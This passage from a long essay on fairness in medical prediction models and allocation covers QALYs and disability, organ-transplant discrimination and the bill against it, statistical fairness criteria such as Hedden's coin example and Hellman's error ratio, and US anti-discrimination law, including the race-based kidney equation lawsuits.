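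The result also depends on the patient's past. Saving someone who was healthy until an accident at 40 and would live ten more years at a quality weight of 0.6 would raise their lifetime total from 40 QALYs to 46. That rescue is worth only 0.14, less than two-thirds as much as the other rescues. A different formula could also rank the patient with the lifelong impairment above or below the healthy one. Prioritarianism therefore lets us value both rescue and cure, but it doesn't guarantee that every disabled patient has an equal claim to be saved.

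It also requires someone to judge that disabled people are worse off, and many disabled people reject that judgement.

### Whose estimate of quality of life?

Doctors tend to be more pessimistic about life with a disability than people who have one. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff at US trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of people with such an injury were. The comparison leaves out people who died or did not answer, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain a gap that wide.

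A more recent survey suggests that the attitude persists. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care*, surveyed 714 US doctors, and 82 per cent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. That is sometimes true. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with serious and lasting disabilities, and 54 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, while the rest did not. Because quality of life varies so much among disabled people, a doctor's general impression is a bad basis for judging one patient.

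The scores in QALYs usually come from members of the public who are asked to imagine being ill, so they can contain the same mistake. Using patients' own ratings would correct some of it, but patients who had adapted well would then have a weaker claim to treatment for the disability itself, as well as a stronger claim to be saved. If people with the impairment rated their lives at 0.9 and the public had rated them at 0.6, switching to the patients' ratings would mean that saving one of them for ten years counted as 9 QALYs instead of 6, while curing the impairment for ten years counted as only 1 QALY instead of 4.

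### Refusing people organ transplants

Organ transplants are a hard case because a refusal can be fatal and there are too few organs for everyone. The US transplant network, OPTN, ranks the patients on the waiting list, but each transplant centre decides whom to put on it. The National Council on Disability's *Organ Transplant Discrimination Against People with Disabilities* (2019) reports that the network's rules do not treat disability as a reason for refusal, but many centres have policies that bar or caution against listing people with intellectual, developmental or psychiatric disabilities, or with HIV. An allocation formula could therefore treat everyone on the list equally even though some disabled patients were never put on it, and checking only the formula would not reveal their exclusion.

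The council, a federal agency that advises the government on disability, attributes many transplant refusals to the beliefs that disabled people have a poorer quality of life and that they won't keep up with the care a new organ requires. That care includes taking several drugs at set times for life. The council replies that a disability unrelated to the failing organ generally has little or no effect on whether a transplant succeeds, and that disabled people who get the support they need are no less likely than others to follow the regimen.

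Some doctors disagree and think that certain disabilities lower the chance that the patient or the organ will survive. The council's general finding can't rule this out for a patient whose condition also damages the heart or lungs, but it does undermine a blanket refusal. For example, a man with an intellectual disability whose sister gives him his tablets every morning may be a safer candidate than a forgetful patient who lives alone.

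The federal bill against such refusals is named after Charlotte Woodward, a woman with Down syndrome who received a heart transplant more than a decade ago, according to the National Down Syndrome Society. Under the House bill as introduced, according to congress.wiki's summary, a provider could consider a disability only if a doctor had examined the patient and found that it affected the safety or success of the transplant. Needing help with care afterwards could not count against patients who had people to provide it. Disability Scoop's *House Votes To Prohibit Disability Discrimination In Organ Transplants* (2025) adds that people who complained of discrimination would get a faster review by federal civil rights officials. Faster review matters because a patient may die before an ordinary case ends.

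Members of Congress first proposed the measure in 2019. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it did not get past a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News. The House passed the present bill in June 2025, and the Senate then approved it with changes. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) reported that the House would consider the Senate's version on 30 November 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If the House accepts the changes, the bill goes to the president.

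Federal law forbids disability discrimination in health care, but the council found that transplant centres often did not know the law applied to them. A law specific to transplants would make the duty harder to overlook. It may not be enough, since the council found that discrimination continued in the nine states that had such laws in 2019.

The summary of the bill also leaves open whether a centre may turn a patient away because a disability slightly lowers the chance of a successful transplant. Suppose a disability lowers a patient's chance of surviving five years with a new organ from 85 to 80 per cent. The centre might accept other patients with an 80 per cent chance. The fairest rule would hold every patient to the same minimum chance of success, whatever lowers that chance. But centres have a reason to be more cautious, because their survival rates are public.

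### Why group statistics miss disability

Comparing a model's results for disabled and non-disabled patients can miss these problems. More than a quarter of US adults have some kind of disability, and their disabilities vary so much that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model understates risk by 5 percentage points for 50 deaf patients and overstates it by 5 points for 50 patients with muscular dystrophy, the average error across all 100 is zero.

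Splitting disabled patients by condition leaves too few in each group to measure a model's accuracy reliably. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 50 have cerebral palsy and five of those have the outcome it predicts. If the model catches four of the five, its true-positive rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 per cent, so the test can't distinguish an excellent model from a dangerous one. Even people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly, since cerebral palsy may cause a slight limp or prevent someone from speaking.

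Even with perfect data, demographic parity would be a poor goal here, for the same reason as in the clinic with two age groups.

Hospital records list diagnoses, mainly for treatment and billing, but seldom describe what a person can do or what help they usually have. Two patients with the same spinal injury code may differ in whether they can breathe unaided. A disability that needs no treatment may not be recorded at all, so a model's developers may count a deaf patient as non-disabled. Hospitals could also ask the six standard questions used in US surveys, which cover hearing, sight, thinking, walking, self-care and doing errands alone. The answers would help identify large differences between patients, but they would not show that a patient with a low coma score has never been able to speak.

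*Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits for disabled people* (Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman, 2025) argues that disability needs separate attention in medical AI. Neher and Wolfson's 2026 framework, described earlier, is designed to discover from the data which patients a model works poorly for. This suits disability better than a fixed list of groups, because the patients at risk might be, for example, those who both use a wheelchair and communicate through a device. The framework can find these patients only if someone has recorded those facts.

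Better records of disability would also carry a risk, because a transplant centre could turn a patient away based on the same note that a doctor uses to correct the patient's coma score. Patients who have been refused treatment this way have good reason to ask who will see the note.

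## Is it unfair to treat groups differently when their needs differ?

A doctor may adjust a coma score to be fair to a patient who has never been able to speak, even though this means treating her differently from other patients. This can be right under a principle, dating back to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently. Health economists call the first half horizontal equity and the second half vertical equity, and Culyer's *Equity* applies these terms to health care.

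Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike cannot settle a case until someone decides which similarities matter. A 75-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same stroke risk have the same need but differ in age and life expectancy. A doctor who would treat them equally and one who would favour the younger patient could both cite the principle.

### Need, benefit and equal health

People can agree that treatment should depend on need and still disagree about what need means. Culyer's *Equality of what in health policy?* distinguishes three meanings: ill health, capacity to benefit, and the resources it would take to exhaust that capacity.

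An invented example shows how much these differ. Two stroke patients, Anna and Ben, have 10 physiotherapy sessions to divide between them. On a health scale from 0 to 100, Anna starts at 40 and would gain 1 point per session, for up to 30 sessions. Ben starts at 60 and would gain 4 points per session, for up to 10.

| How to share the sessions | Anna gets | Ben gets | Anna's health | Ben's health |
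|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5 | 5 | 45 | 80 |
| In proportion to ill health (60 to 40) | 6 | 4 | 46 | 76 |
| In proportion to what each would gain from all ten (10 to 40) | 2 | 8 | 42 | 92 |
| In proportion to the sessions each could use (30 to 10) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 70 |
| To bring their health as close as possible | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |

Sharing by ill health gives Anna more sessions, yet it widens the gap between her and Ben from 20 points to 30, because Ben benefits more from each session. Culyer and Wagstaff, in *Need, equality and social justice*, accordingly deny any link between distribution by need and equality. In the fourth row, oddly, Anna gets most of the sessions partly because each one helps her so little.

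In *Need, equity and equality in health and health care* (1992), Culyer and Wagstaff argue that equal spending per head leads to anomalies, as does spending in proportion to need, initial health or capacity to benefit, and that only equal health avoids them. In a journal article the following year, they concluded that health care should bring people's health as close to equality as feasible.

Aiming for equal health can reduce total health. In the table, it leaves the two patients with 110 points between them, while giving Ben every session would have produced 140. Equal health is also a more realistic aim for some groups than for others. No amount of care will make 75-year-olds as healthy as 45-year-olds, so a hospital that pursued equal health between age groups could spend its whole budget on the old and still fail. A gap in health between racial groups is a more plausible target, since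 much of it comes from circumstances that a society could change.

Anyone who accepts a principle other than equal shares should therefore expect groups with different needs to receive different amounts of care, with the size of the difference depending on the principle.

### A fair prediction that fails almost every test

Statistical fairness criteria compare groups but don't specify which of these principles to follow, and some philosophers doubt that most of the criteria measure fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, supports this doubt with a thought experiment. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

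Suppose 12 people in room A have coins that land heads 75 per cent of the time, and 8 have coins that land heads 12.5 per cent of the time. In room B, the rate is 60 per cent for 10 people's coins and 40 per cent for the other 10. If everyone flips once and the coins land heads at exactly these rates, half the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
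| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity and equalized odds, along with every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration. The earlier impossibility results apply only when base rates differ, but here the base rates are the same. The algorithm makes more errors in Room B only because the coins there are closer to 50/50, much as a ward of borderline cases will have more misdiagnoses than a ward of obvious ones.

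Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that the rate depends on who else is in the data. In the first stroke model, the rate for older patients was 73 per cent (48 of 66). If the clinic added 66 very fit 75-year-olds whom the model correctly left unflagged, the rate would fall to 36 per cent without changing any patient's treatment.

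Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in a room doesn't alter anyone's coin. But he claims only that a prediction can fail these criteria and still be fair, and one example is enough to prove that. Failing the criteria could still be a warning sign of unfairness.

A second reply is that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas predictions about people usually rest on data about other people. Hertweck (2023) makes this objection in *People are not coins*, which summarises a paper written with Eleonora Viganò and others. A patient's "40 per cent risk" means that 40 of every 100 patients who resembled them had a stroke. Somebody chose which resemblances to use, and the patient can dispute that choice. This is a good reason not to assume that a medical risk score is as unobjectionable as a coin's label, though it doesn't show that equal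 error rates would fix a bad score.

Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't ordinarily think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, weigh the moral arguments for calibration against those for equal error rates. Calibration also isn't enough to make a model fair. The American model that predicted medical costs was about equally accurate on costs for Black and white patients, but it still passed over sicker Black patients.

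Calibration can also require a model to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 10 per cent coin and everyone in room B a 30 per cent coin, the only calibrated predictions would be based on the room. If he had to choose between calibration and the demand that an algorithm ignore groups, Hedden would give up the demand. The same choice arises over using age to predict strokes.

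### What unequal errors can reveal

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives error rates a larger role. Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy is relevant to what we should believe about someone with a given score, but fairness is about how to act. A decision-maker has to weigh false positives against false negatives. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. It would be unfair to strike that balance differently for Black and white people, so Hellman compares the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate in each group.

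In the stroke model, that ratio was about 12 for older patients (73 per cent to 6) and 0.3 for younger ones (14 to 50). The model used the same threshold for everyone, so the gap doesn't mean it was set to treat a missed stroke as worse at 75 than at 45. Hellman acknowledges that the ratio also reflects how much evidence there is about each group, so a difference doesn't prove unfairness. It does give a reason to check whether the data are wrong, or are accurate because of an earlier injustice. That reason is stronger for groups with a history of mistreatment, so it carries more weight in comparisons by race than in comparisons of two random groups.

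Hellman's preferred remedy is to make models more accurate, if necessary by letting race affect how much weight they give other facts. The colorectal cancer model did this by giving family history less weight for Black patients.

In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling consider Hellman's ratio the most promising statistical measure for medicine, because doctors already report both false positives and false negatives. But the harms of these errors also have to be weighed. Suppose a skin cancer model misses one more cancer among Black patients than among white patients, and a missed cancer does as much harm as 20 needless biopsies. The harms to the two groups are equal if white patients have 20 more needless biopsies than Black patients. A hospital could reach that balance by ordering pointless biopsies for white patients, so Grote and Keeling don't think a formal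 measure is sufficient.

### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Part of this dispute comes from using one measure to judge the fairness of both predictions and allocations. Beigang (2022) separates the two in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. A prediction is unfair if it contains systematic errors about a group, while an allocation is unfair if it distributes a good on the wrong grounds, even when every prediction is correct.

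Beigang illustrates the difference with two employers. One holds the biased belief that women can't work hard, but still reaches an unbiased outcome by hiring the better-qualified woman because her record is so much stronger. The other correctly predicts that people whose parents work at the firm will be more productive, but unfairly gives the jobs to people with connections and hires few children of recent immigrants. A transplant centre could make the second employer's mistake if it favoured patients who live near a good hospital. These patients may well do better after surgery, but their address is a poor reason to give them an organ.

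Beigang tests an allocation by assuming perfect predictions and listing the facts that decisions must depend on and the facts they must not. If need is on the first list and age is on the second, the two requirements conflict wherever older people are sicker. Beigang resolves this by allowing conditional requirements, such as that age must make no difference among people with the same need. This example is a form of conditional demographic parity. The lists themselves have to come from a theory of justice.

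Grote and Keeling take their account of fairness from the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. They say that a patient who needs a medical resource has a claim to it. Suppose the earlier clinic, with 300 older and 50 younger patients in need, had only 175 courses of treatment. If the claims were equally strong, the clinic could meet half of them in each group by treating 150 older patients and 25 younger ones. The treatment rates would be 15 per cent for the older group and 2.5 per cent for the younger, but nobody could complain that their group's claims counted for less. However, "need" here could still have any of Culyer's meanings, so this argument doesn't settle Anna and Ben's case.

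Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, add that when a doctor makes the final decision, that decision is what has to be fair. They discuss a model by Emma Pierson and colleagues that estimates knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade these X-rays with a scale that was developed decades ago on white British patients and explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. The new model was trained on patients' own reports of their pain, in a sample that was 20 per cent Black, and explained much more of this extra pain.

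Grote and Keeling suppose, for the sake of argument, that the model is less accurate for white patients. A requirement of equal accuracy would rule it out, even though doctors could use it to find pain they had been missing and rely on other evidence for white patients. Grote and Keeling would allow the model if the resulting diagnoses were fair.

This is sensible but demanding for doctors, who have to know about the bias and correct it. When doctors reviewed the scores from the American cost model, they hardly changed the share of Black patients who got extra help. Some systems don't have this safeguard at all. For example, the UK liver score determines which patient gets the first offer.

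### When an injustice caused the difference

A difference in need can be real and still be unfair. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *It Matters How We Define Health Care Equity*, Margaret Whitehead proposed in 1992 that a difference in health is inequitable if it is unnecessary, avoidable and unfair. Kidney failure caused by years without affordable diabetes care meets this definition. The higher risk of stroke that comes with ageing mostly does not, because nobody can avoid ageing. Climbers' broken legs are avoidable, but they don't meet the definition either because few people would call them unfair.

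The test relies on a prior view of what is unfair. Le Grand (1987) offers one in *Equity, Health, and Health Care*, objecting that the usual principles ignore how people became ill and how much control they had over the causes. This view explains the case of the climbers, but it is harder to apply to a smoker who started at 14 in a town where everyone smoked. It also doesn't distinguish bad luck from injustice, since both are beyond a patient's control.

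Whitehead's definition of fair health care is simpler: equal access and equal use for equal need, whatever caused the need. On this view, the cause of a disease is relevant to what a society should prevent but not to whom a hospital should treat first.

Some people think patients who were wronged should get priority. Suppose two patients have equally severe liver failure and would gain equally from the only available liver, but one of them caught hepatitis from blood that a public hospital had failed to screen. The health service owes that patient something it doesn't owe the other. But the other patient did nothing wrong and might die if the liver is used as compensation, which the health service could at least partly provide in money. The argument is weaker still when a model's only evidence of past harm is a patient's race, because group membership doesn't show who was harmed or by how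 much. The kidney waiting-time credits largely avoided this problem by restoring waiting time to people whose records showed how much they had lost.

The usual reply is that giving priority by need already favours the wronged group. For example, a disease might have affected 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, but damp housing doubled the number in one group to 200. A hospital that treats everyone in need will treat twice as many people from that group, without needing to work out whose illness the damp caused. If treatment is scarce, giving the wronged group any further priority would sometimes mean passing over a sicker patient from the other group.

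This reply also limits how far Hellman's worry about "compounding injustice" applies to medicine. A parole board compounds injustice, for example, when it keeps a prisoner in jail because childhood abuse has made reoffending more likely. A higher risk score leads to worse treatment for the prisoner, but in medicine it usually leads to help. When injustice has increased a patient's need, a model that reflects that need therefore helps to compensate for the injustice.

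The reply fails when injustice lowers a patient's capacity to benefit and the hospital allocates by benefit. Suppose two patients will both die within a year without a transplant. Each would once have gained 12 years from it, but untreated diabetes has damaged one patient's heart, and that patient would now gain only 6. A rule based on need ranks them equally, but a rule based on benefit gives the organ to the healthier patient, so the earlier neglect harms the other patient a second time. To restore the tie, the hospital would have to count each of the wronged patient's years twice, and choosing that patient would mean 6 fewer years of life from the organ.

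Some people doubt that this wrongs the patient in a special way. A speaker at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) questioned the idea of compounding an individual's past injustice, and thought it more important to avoid sustaining patterns that will cause future injustice. This view focuses less on one patient's history and more on whether, for example, a rule based on benefit keeps a whole community at the back of the queue. On either view, a hospital should first see whether it can restore the lost benefit, for example by treating the heart disease before the transplant.

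Giving priority to the patients with the greatest need can also fail when injustice hides that need, as it did in the cost model, or when a patient has become too ill to treat. Someone whose cancer was curable a year ago may now have the greatest need on the ward but nothing to gain from surgery.

### Which causes may count

If what matters is how a difference arose, it seems natural to build causes into the definition of fairness. Counterfactual fairness, which requires the same score whatever the patient's group, is one way to do this. If Sₐ and S_b are the scores the patient would get as a member of groups a and b, and X is the rest of the record, then for every score s

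P(Sₐ = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S_b = s | X = x, A = a).

To check this, a researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and uses the patient's record to estimate the background factors that group membership didn't affect. The researcher then changes the patient's group and works out what else would have changed.

Path-specific fairness lets the attribute influence the score by some routes but not others. Suppose that belonging to group a affects a kidney patient's score in two ways. Poor access to care has damaged their kidneys, which adds 6 points for need. It has also led to fewer blood tests, so their record contains fewer signs of disease and the model subtracts 4 points.

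| Routes the designer permits | Extra points for the patient in group a |
|---|---|
| Both, as in the records | 2 |
| Neither, as in strict counterfactual fairness | 0 |
| Kidney damage only | 6 |

The third row is the right answer for a hospital that wants to treat people by need. The original score gave the patient too small an advantage, and strict counterfactual fairness would remove even that. But the diagram doesn't determine which routes to permit, so someone has to decide that real kidney damage should count, even though injustice caused it, and that missing tests should not. Similarly, for age, a designer might permit the route through stiff arteries but forbid the one through a doctor's belief that old people don't benefit from surgery.

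The diagram may also be wrong, and it isn't always clear what changing an attribute means. Treating a 75-year-old as if they were 45 could mean only removing 30 years of wear on their arteries, or it could also mean assuming they grew up when fewer people smoked, and the two interpretations give different scores.

### Patients who would respond alike

Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang proposed another definition, principal fairness, which compares people according to how a decision would affect them. In medicine, that means sorting patients by what would happen to them both with treatment and without it. Patients of the same type must have the same chance of treatment in every group:

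P(D = 1 | Y⁰, Y¹, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y⁰, Y¹, A = b).

Here is an invented example, leaving out the patients whom treatment would kill.

| | Treatment would save them | Would die even with treatment | Would survive anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older patients | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 younger patients | 10 | 2 | 88 |

A doctor who knew each patient's type would treat the 40 older and 10 younger people whom treatment would save. This satisfies principal fairness but not demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds if the outcome is death without treatment, because the doctor treats 67 per cent of the older patients who would otherwise die and 83 per cent of the younger ones. These rates differ even though the doctor has made no mistakes, because equalized odds groups together everyone who would die untreated, including those whom treatment can't help.

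In practice, researchers can only estimate how common each type is, for the same reason that capacity to benefit is hard to measure.

The definition also judges patients alike by something close to their capacity to benefit, but it leaves much else open. If the outcome is five-year survival, for example, any years beyond that don't count, as in the UK liver score. A hospital that treated only people who would survive anyway, at the same rate in each group, would also pass the test. And if late diagnosis had moved ten patients in one group from the first column to the second, the hospital could deny them treatment along with everyone else beyond help and still satisfy principal fairness.

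## Why does the law treat race, age and disability differently?

The formula for principal fairness is the same whether A stands for race, age or disability, but the law treats the three differently. A hospital can often defend using a patient's age, can rarely defend putting a patient at a disadvantage because of race, and may break the law by ignoring a disability.

### The US rule on clinical tools

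Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", known as 45 CFR 92.210. Under the text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. A hospital that receives federal money must:

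- avoid discriminating through its use of these tools
- keep making reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected attribute
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies

The ban took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until May 2025 to comply with the other two duties. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources.

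A hospital that uses the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke score has to identify it, because age and sex are inputs, but doesn't have to stop using it. The model that predicted medical costs and passed over sicker Black patients did not use race, but the duties to identify and mitigate would have covered it because it used age and sex. They would not cover a similar model that used no protected attributes. In the preamble to the regulations, available on GovInfo, HHS explained that there are too many proxies for race for hospitals to find them all. The general ban still applies to proxies, and HHS advised caution with tools known to use them. But a hospital might discover such a problem only by comparing the health of patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and the provision doesn't explicitly require that.

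The preamble cites the race-adjusted kidney equation as an example of a discriminatory tool, on the grounds that Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure to get the same care. That was true only when the equation overestimated a patient's kidney function, and studies that measured kidney function directly disagreed about how often this happened.

HHS did not ban protected attributes as inputs, and it allows tools that identify and address health disparities, provided their use isn't itself unlawful discrimination. It treats race as more suspect than age because age more often has an evidence-based clinical purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that HHS did not discuss when race might be clinically relevant, and warned that the extra burden could push hospitals towards tools that leave race out but are more biased. For example, removing race from the colorectal cancer model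 described earlier would have meant fewer tests for Black patients. HHS judges such cases individually, so a hospital can't be sure in advance that using race to correct for poor records is lawful.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force, including the one on clinical tools. By early December 2026, HHS did not appear to have announced any enforcement action under that provision.

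Hospitals may also get less information about the tools they buy. Developers of certified health software currently must supply a "model card" for AI tools, with details such as the training data, intended patients and known risks. HHS had pointed hospitals to these disclosures, but Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the department has since proposed revising the requirement.

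### When age can stand in for something else

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes, but with broad exceptions. A programme may use any "reasonable factors other than age", even if they affect older people more. It may also use age itself if age is a reasonable measure of another characteristic, measuring that characteristic directly for each person is impractical, and the programme needs to know it to operate normally or achieve an objective set by statute.

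HHS illustrated the test with a medical school that rejects applicants aged 35 or over because it wants graduates to practise for as long as possible. Age is a reasonable guide to the length of a career, which the school can't measure in advance. HHS still concluded that the school would fail the test, because the school's basic objective is to train competent doctors, and it can't exclude people by age on general grounds of efficiency.

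Eidelson applied the test to the US plan to give the best kidneys to the candidates with the longest predicted survival. Age seems to pass the first part, since it stands in for conditions such as heart disease that are missing from the national transplant records. It is less clear whether the network needs to predict survival at all. The transplant statute requires it to distribute organs "equitably", which could support either side. But federal regulations require the network to make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them. This gives it a better argument than the medical school had, because getting more years from each kidney is arguably part of its job. Eidelson was tentative in this conclusion because courts had almost never interpreted the exception.

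The legal case for using age could weaken as measurement improves. If transplant centres recorded the condition of every candidate's heart and arteries, perhaps by using AI to read routine scans, the network would find it harder to argue that measuring these risks directly was impractical.

The main test under the Act is whether age is a good enough means to a programme's ends. Eidelson also objects that a rule can pass this test and still imply that older people's lives count for less, as the protesters wearing price tags believed. Eidelson worries that once experts have shown that age predicts survival, the legal test will end the public debate before anyone asks whether the rule treats old people as equals. This is a fair criticism of relying on the law to settle the moral question, but it is less clear that courts could do better, because supporters and opponents of the kidney plan disagreed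 about what its rule expressed.

### When identical treatment excludes people

A symptom checker that works only by telephone treats deaf and hearing patients identically, but deaf patients can't use it. US law therefore requires hospitals to make "reasonable modifications" for disabled people when these are necessary to avoid discrimination, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. Adjusting a coma score for a patient who has never been able to speak is one such modification. Hospitals have no similar duty to adjust a score for a patient's race.

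The duty has limits. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tennessee to pay for only 14 days of hospital care a year under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 27 per cent of disabled patients who used hospitals needed more than 14 days, compared with 8 per cent of other patients. The court allowed the limit because disabled people had meaningful access to the same 14 days as everyone else. So a hospital must remove barriers to its services, but the law doesn't generally entitle a group to more care because its members are sicker.

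In May 2024 HHS issued more specific rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. A hospital may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will be a burden on others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It may refuse if the best available evidence shows that the treatment isn't appropriate for that patient. A surgeon could therefore consider whether muscular dystrophy has weakened a patient's breathing muscles, but could not turn someone away just for using a wheelchair.

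The 2024 rule also bars insurers and hospitals from limiting a disabled person's access to care by using a measure that discounts extra years of life because of the disability. In the earlier example, ten more years counted as 10 QALYs for one patient and 6 for another with a permanent impairment. A Medicaid programme that covered the treatment only for the first patient on that basis would probably break the rule. The rule doesn't prohibit every use of QALYs, so an insurer could still use them to compare how much two arthritis drugs improve quality of life.

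Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024, objecting mainly to its position on gender dysphoria and its requirements for care in the community. In *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, HHS later proposed its own change on gender identity. Neither the lawsuit nor the proposal was mainly about treatment decisions or QALYs.

### Black patients' lawsuits over the kidney equation

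Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes and has no exception like the one for age. Courts also apply a stricter test under the US Constitution to race than to age. A government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while its use of age needs only a rational basis.

*At Heart of Intentionality* (Offner, 2025) lists three lawsuits by Black patients over the race multiplier in the kidney equation. All three name the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran the national transplant system under a federal contract.

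One of these patients, Dexter Welch, began dialysis in 2018 and joined the waiting list in 2019. In late 2023 his hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, found a 2011 test result showing an eGFR of 23 with the multiplier and 19 without it. Welch received credit for 2,417 more days of waiting, about 6.6 years. By then he was too ill for a transplant, and the hospital had made him inactive on the list.

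Vanderbilt argued that the multiplier had been the national standard of care, that its laboratory reported both values for every patient, and that it followed the same process for everyone. It also denied that race was the reason Welch had no kidney. Welch replied that a process that includes a racial multiplier isn't the same for everyone. His expert estimated that with the extra waiting time he would certainly have received at least two suitable offers.

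In the 2025 ruling in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, reproduced on FindLaw, the judge sent the claim against Vanderbilt to a jury. The hospital had applied the multiplier solely because of race, and an executive had linked it to "sources of racism" when dropping it in 2020. Staff then drafted a message that told patients the formula had changed but did not mention race. The judge rejected the Title VI claim against UNOS because its federal contract was payment for services, not financial assistance. No verdict appears to have been reported.

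In the message, the executive also said that students and residents had found no link between race and kidney function. That may be true of kidney function itself, but Hsu and colleagues found higher creatinine in Black patients than in others with the same measured function. A jury could hear this evidence, though it might not be enough to clear the hospital. The main defence under the age law is to show that age accurately stands in for something else. Title VI has no equivalent defence for race, so even a multiplier that improved average accuracy could be unlawful.

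Other courts have let claims against UNOS continue. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports that in February 2026 a Georgia judge refused to dismiss a Black veteran's Title VI suit. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Tennessee ruling, because UNOS also lost at that early stage in Tennessee and won only after the judge examined its contract.

In California, Anthony Randall is suing UNOS and Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles on behalf of a proposed class of Black patients. The judge heard arguments in February 2026 on whether the case could proceed as a class action but did not rule immediately, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). No decision appears to have been reported since.

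### The petition against equity plans

In 2025 the conservative legal group America First Legal used the same statute to attack a policy meant to help disadvantaged patients. It petitioned the government to repeal an entire federal programme, begun that July, that pays kidney transplant hospitals partly according to how many transplants they perform. Hospitals in the programme could submit "health equity plans" that identified gaps between groups, set targets and described how the hospital would close the gaps. America First Legal argued that the plans were not really voluntary, because they were part of a compulsory programme, and that they encouraged hospitals to pass over patients in urgent need because of race.

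The petitioners' concern about targets was reasonable, because a hospital that promised a certain racial mix of transplants might feel pressure to select patients by race. But a hospital could close a gap without ranking anyone by race, by finding patients nobody had referred or helping patients complete their tests. The national network, not the equity plan, sets the order in which patients on the list receive offers. The group's public statement gives no example of a patient who lost a kidney because of a plan.

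The government removed the plans in June 2026 but kept the programme. *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, cites a presidential order against diversity programmes and the time the plans took. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that transplant decisions should rest on "objective and measurable medical criteria", not race.

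Welch and the petitioners both argued that a patient's race should not affect their place in the queue. They disagreed about whether the greater danger came from an old formula that delayed Black patients or from new efforts to help them.

### Unequal effects without unequal rules

HHS's Title VI regulations also banned funded programmes from using methods that had a discriminatory effect by race, even without intent, until HHS removed the ban in July 2026. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over such effects, so the change mainly affects government enforcement. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS also removed a provision that let programmes give race special consideration to reach underserved groups.

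HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged "racial balancing". Demographic parity does carry this risk, because equalising treatment rates between racial groups with different needs requires a different threshold for each group, which could itself be intentional discrimination.

The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that a similar change at the Justice Department will make harmful effects harder to find and remedy. The cost model supports this argument, because it never used race and its designers need not have intended any harm. It also shows that checking for unequal effects doesn't have to lead to quotas, since the solution was to predict illness instead of cost. HHS will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent, but that may not help when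 a harmful model results from a careless choice of target.

### The British comparison

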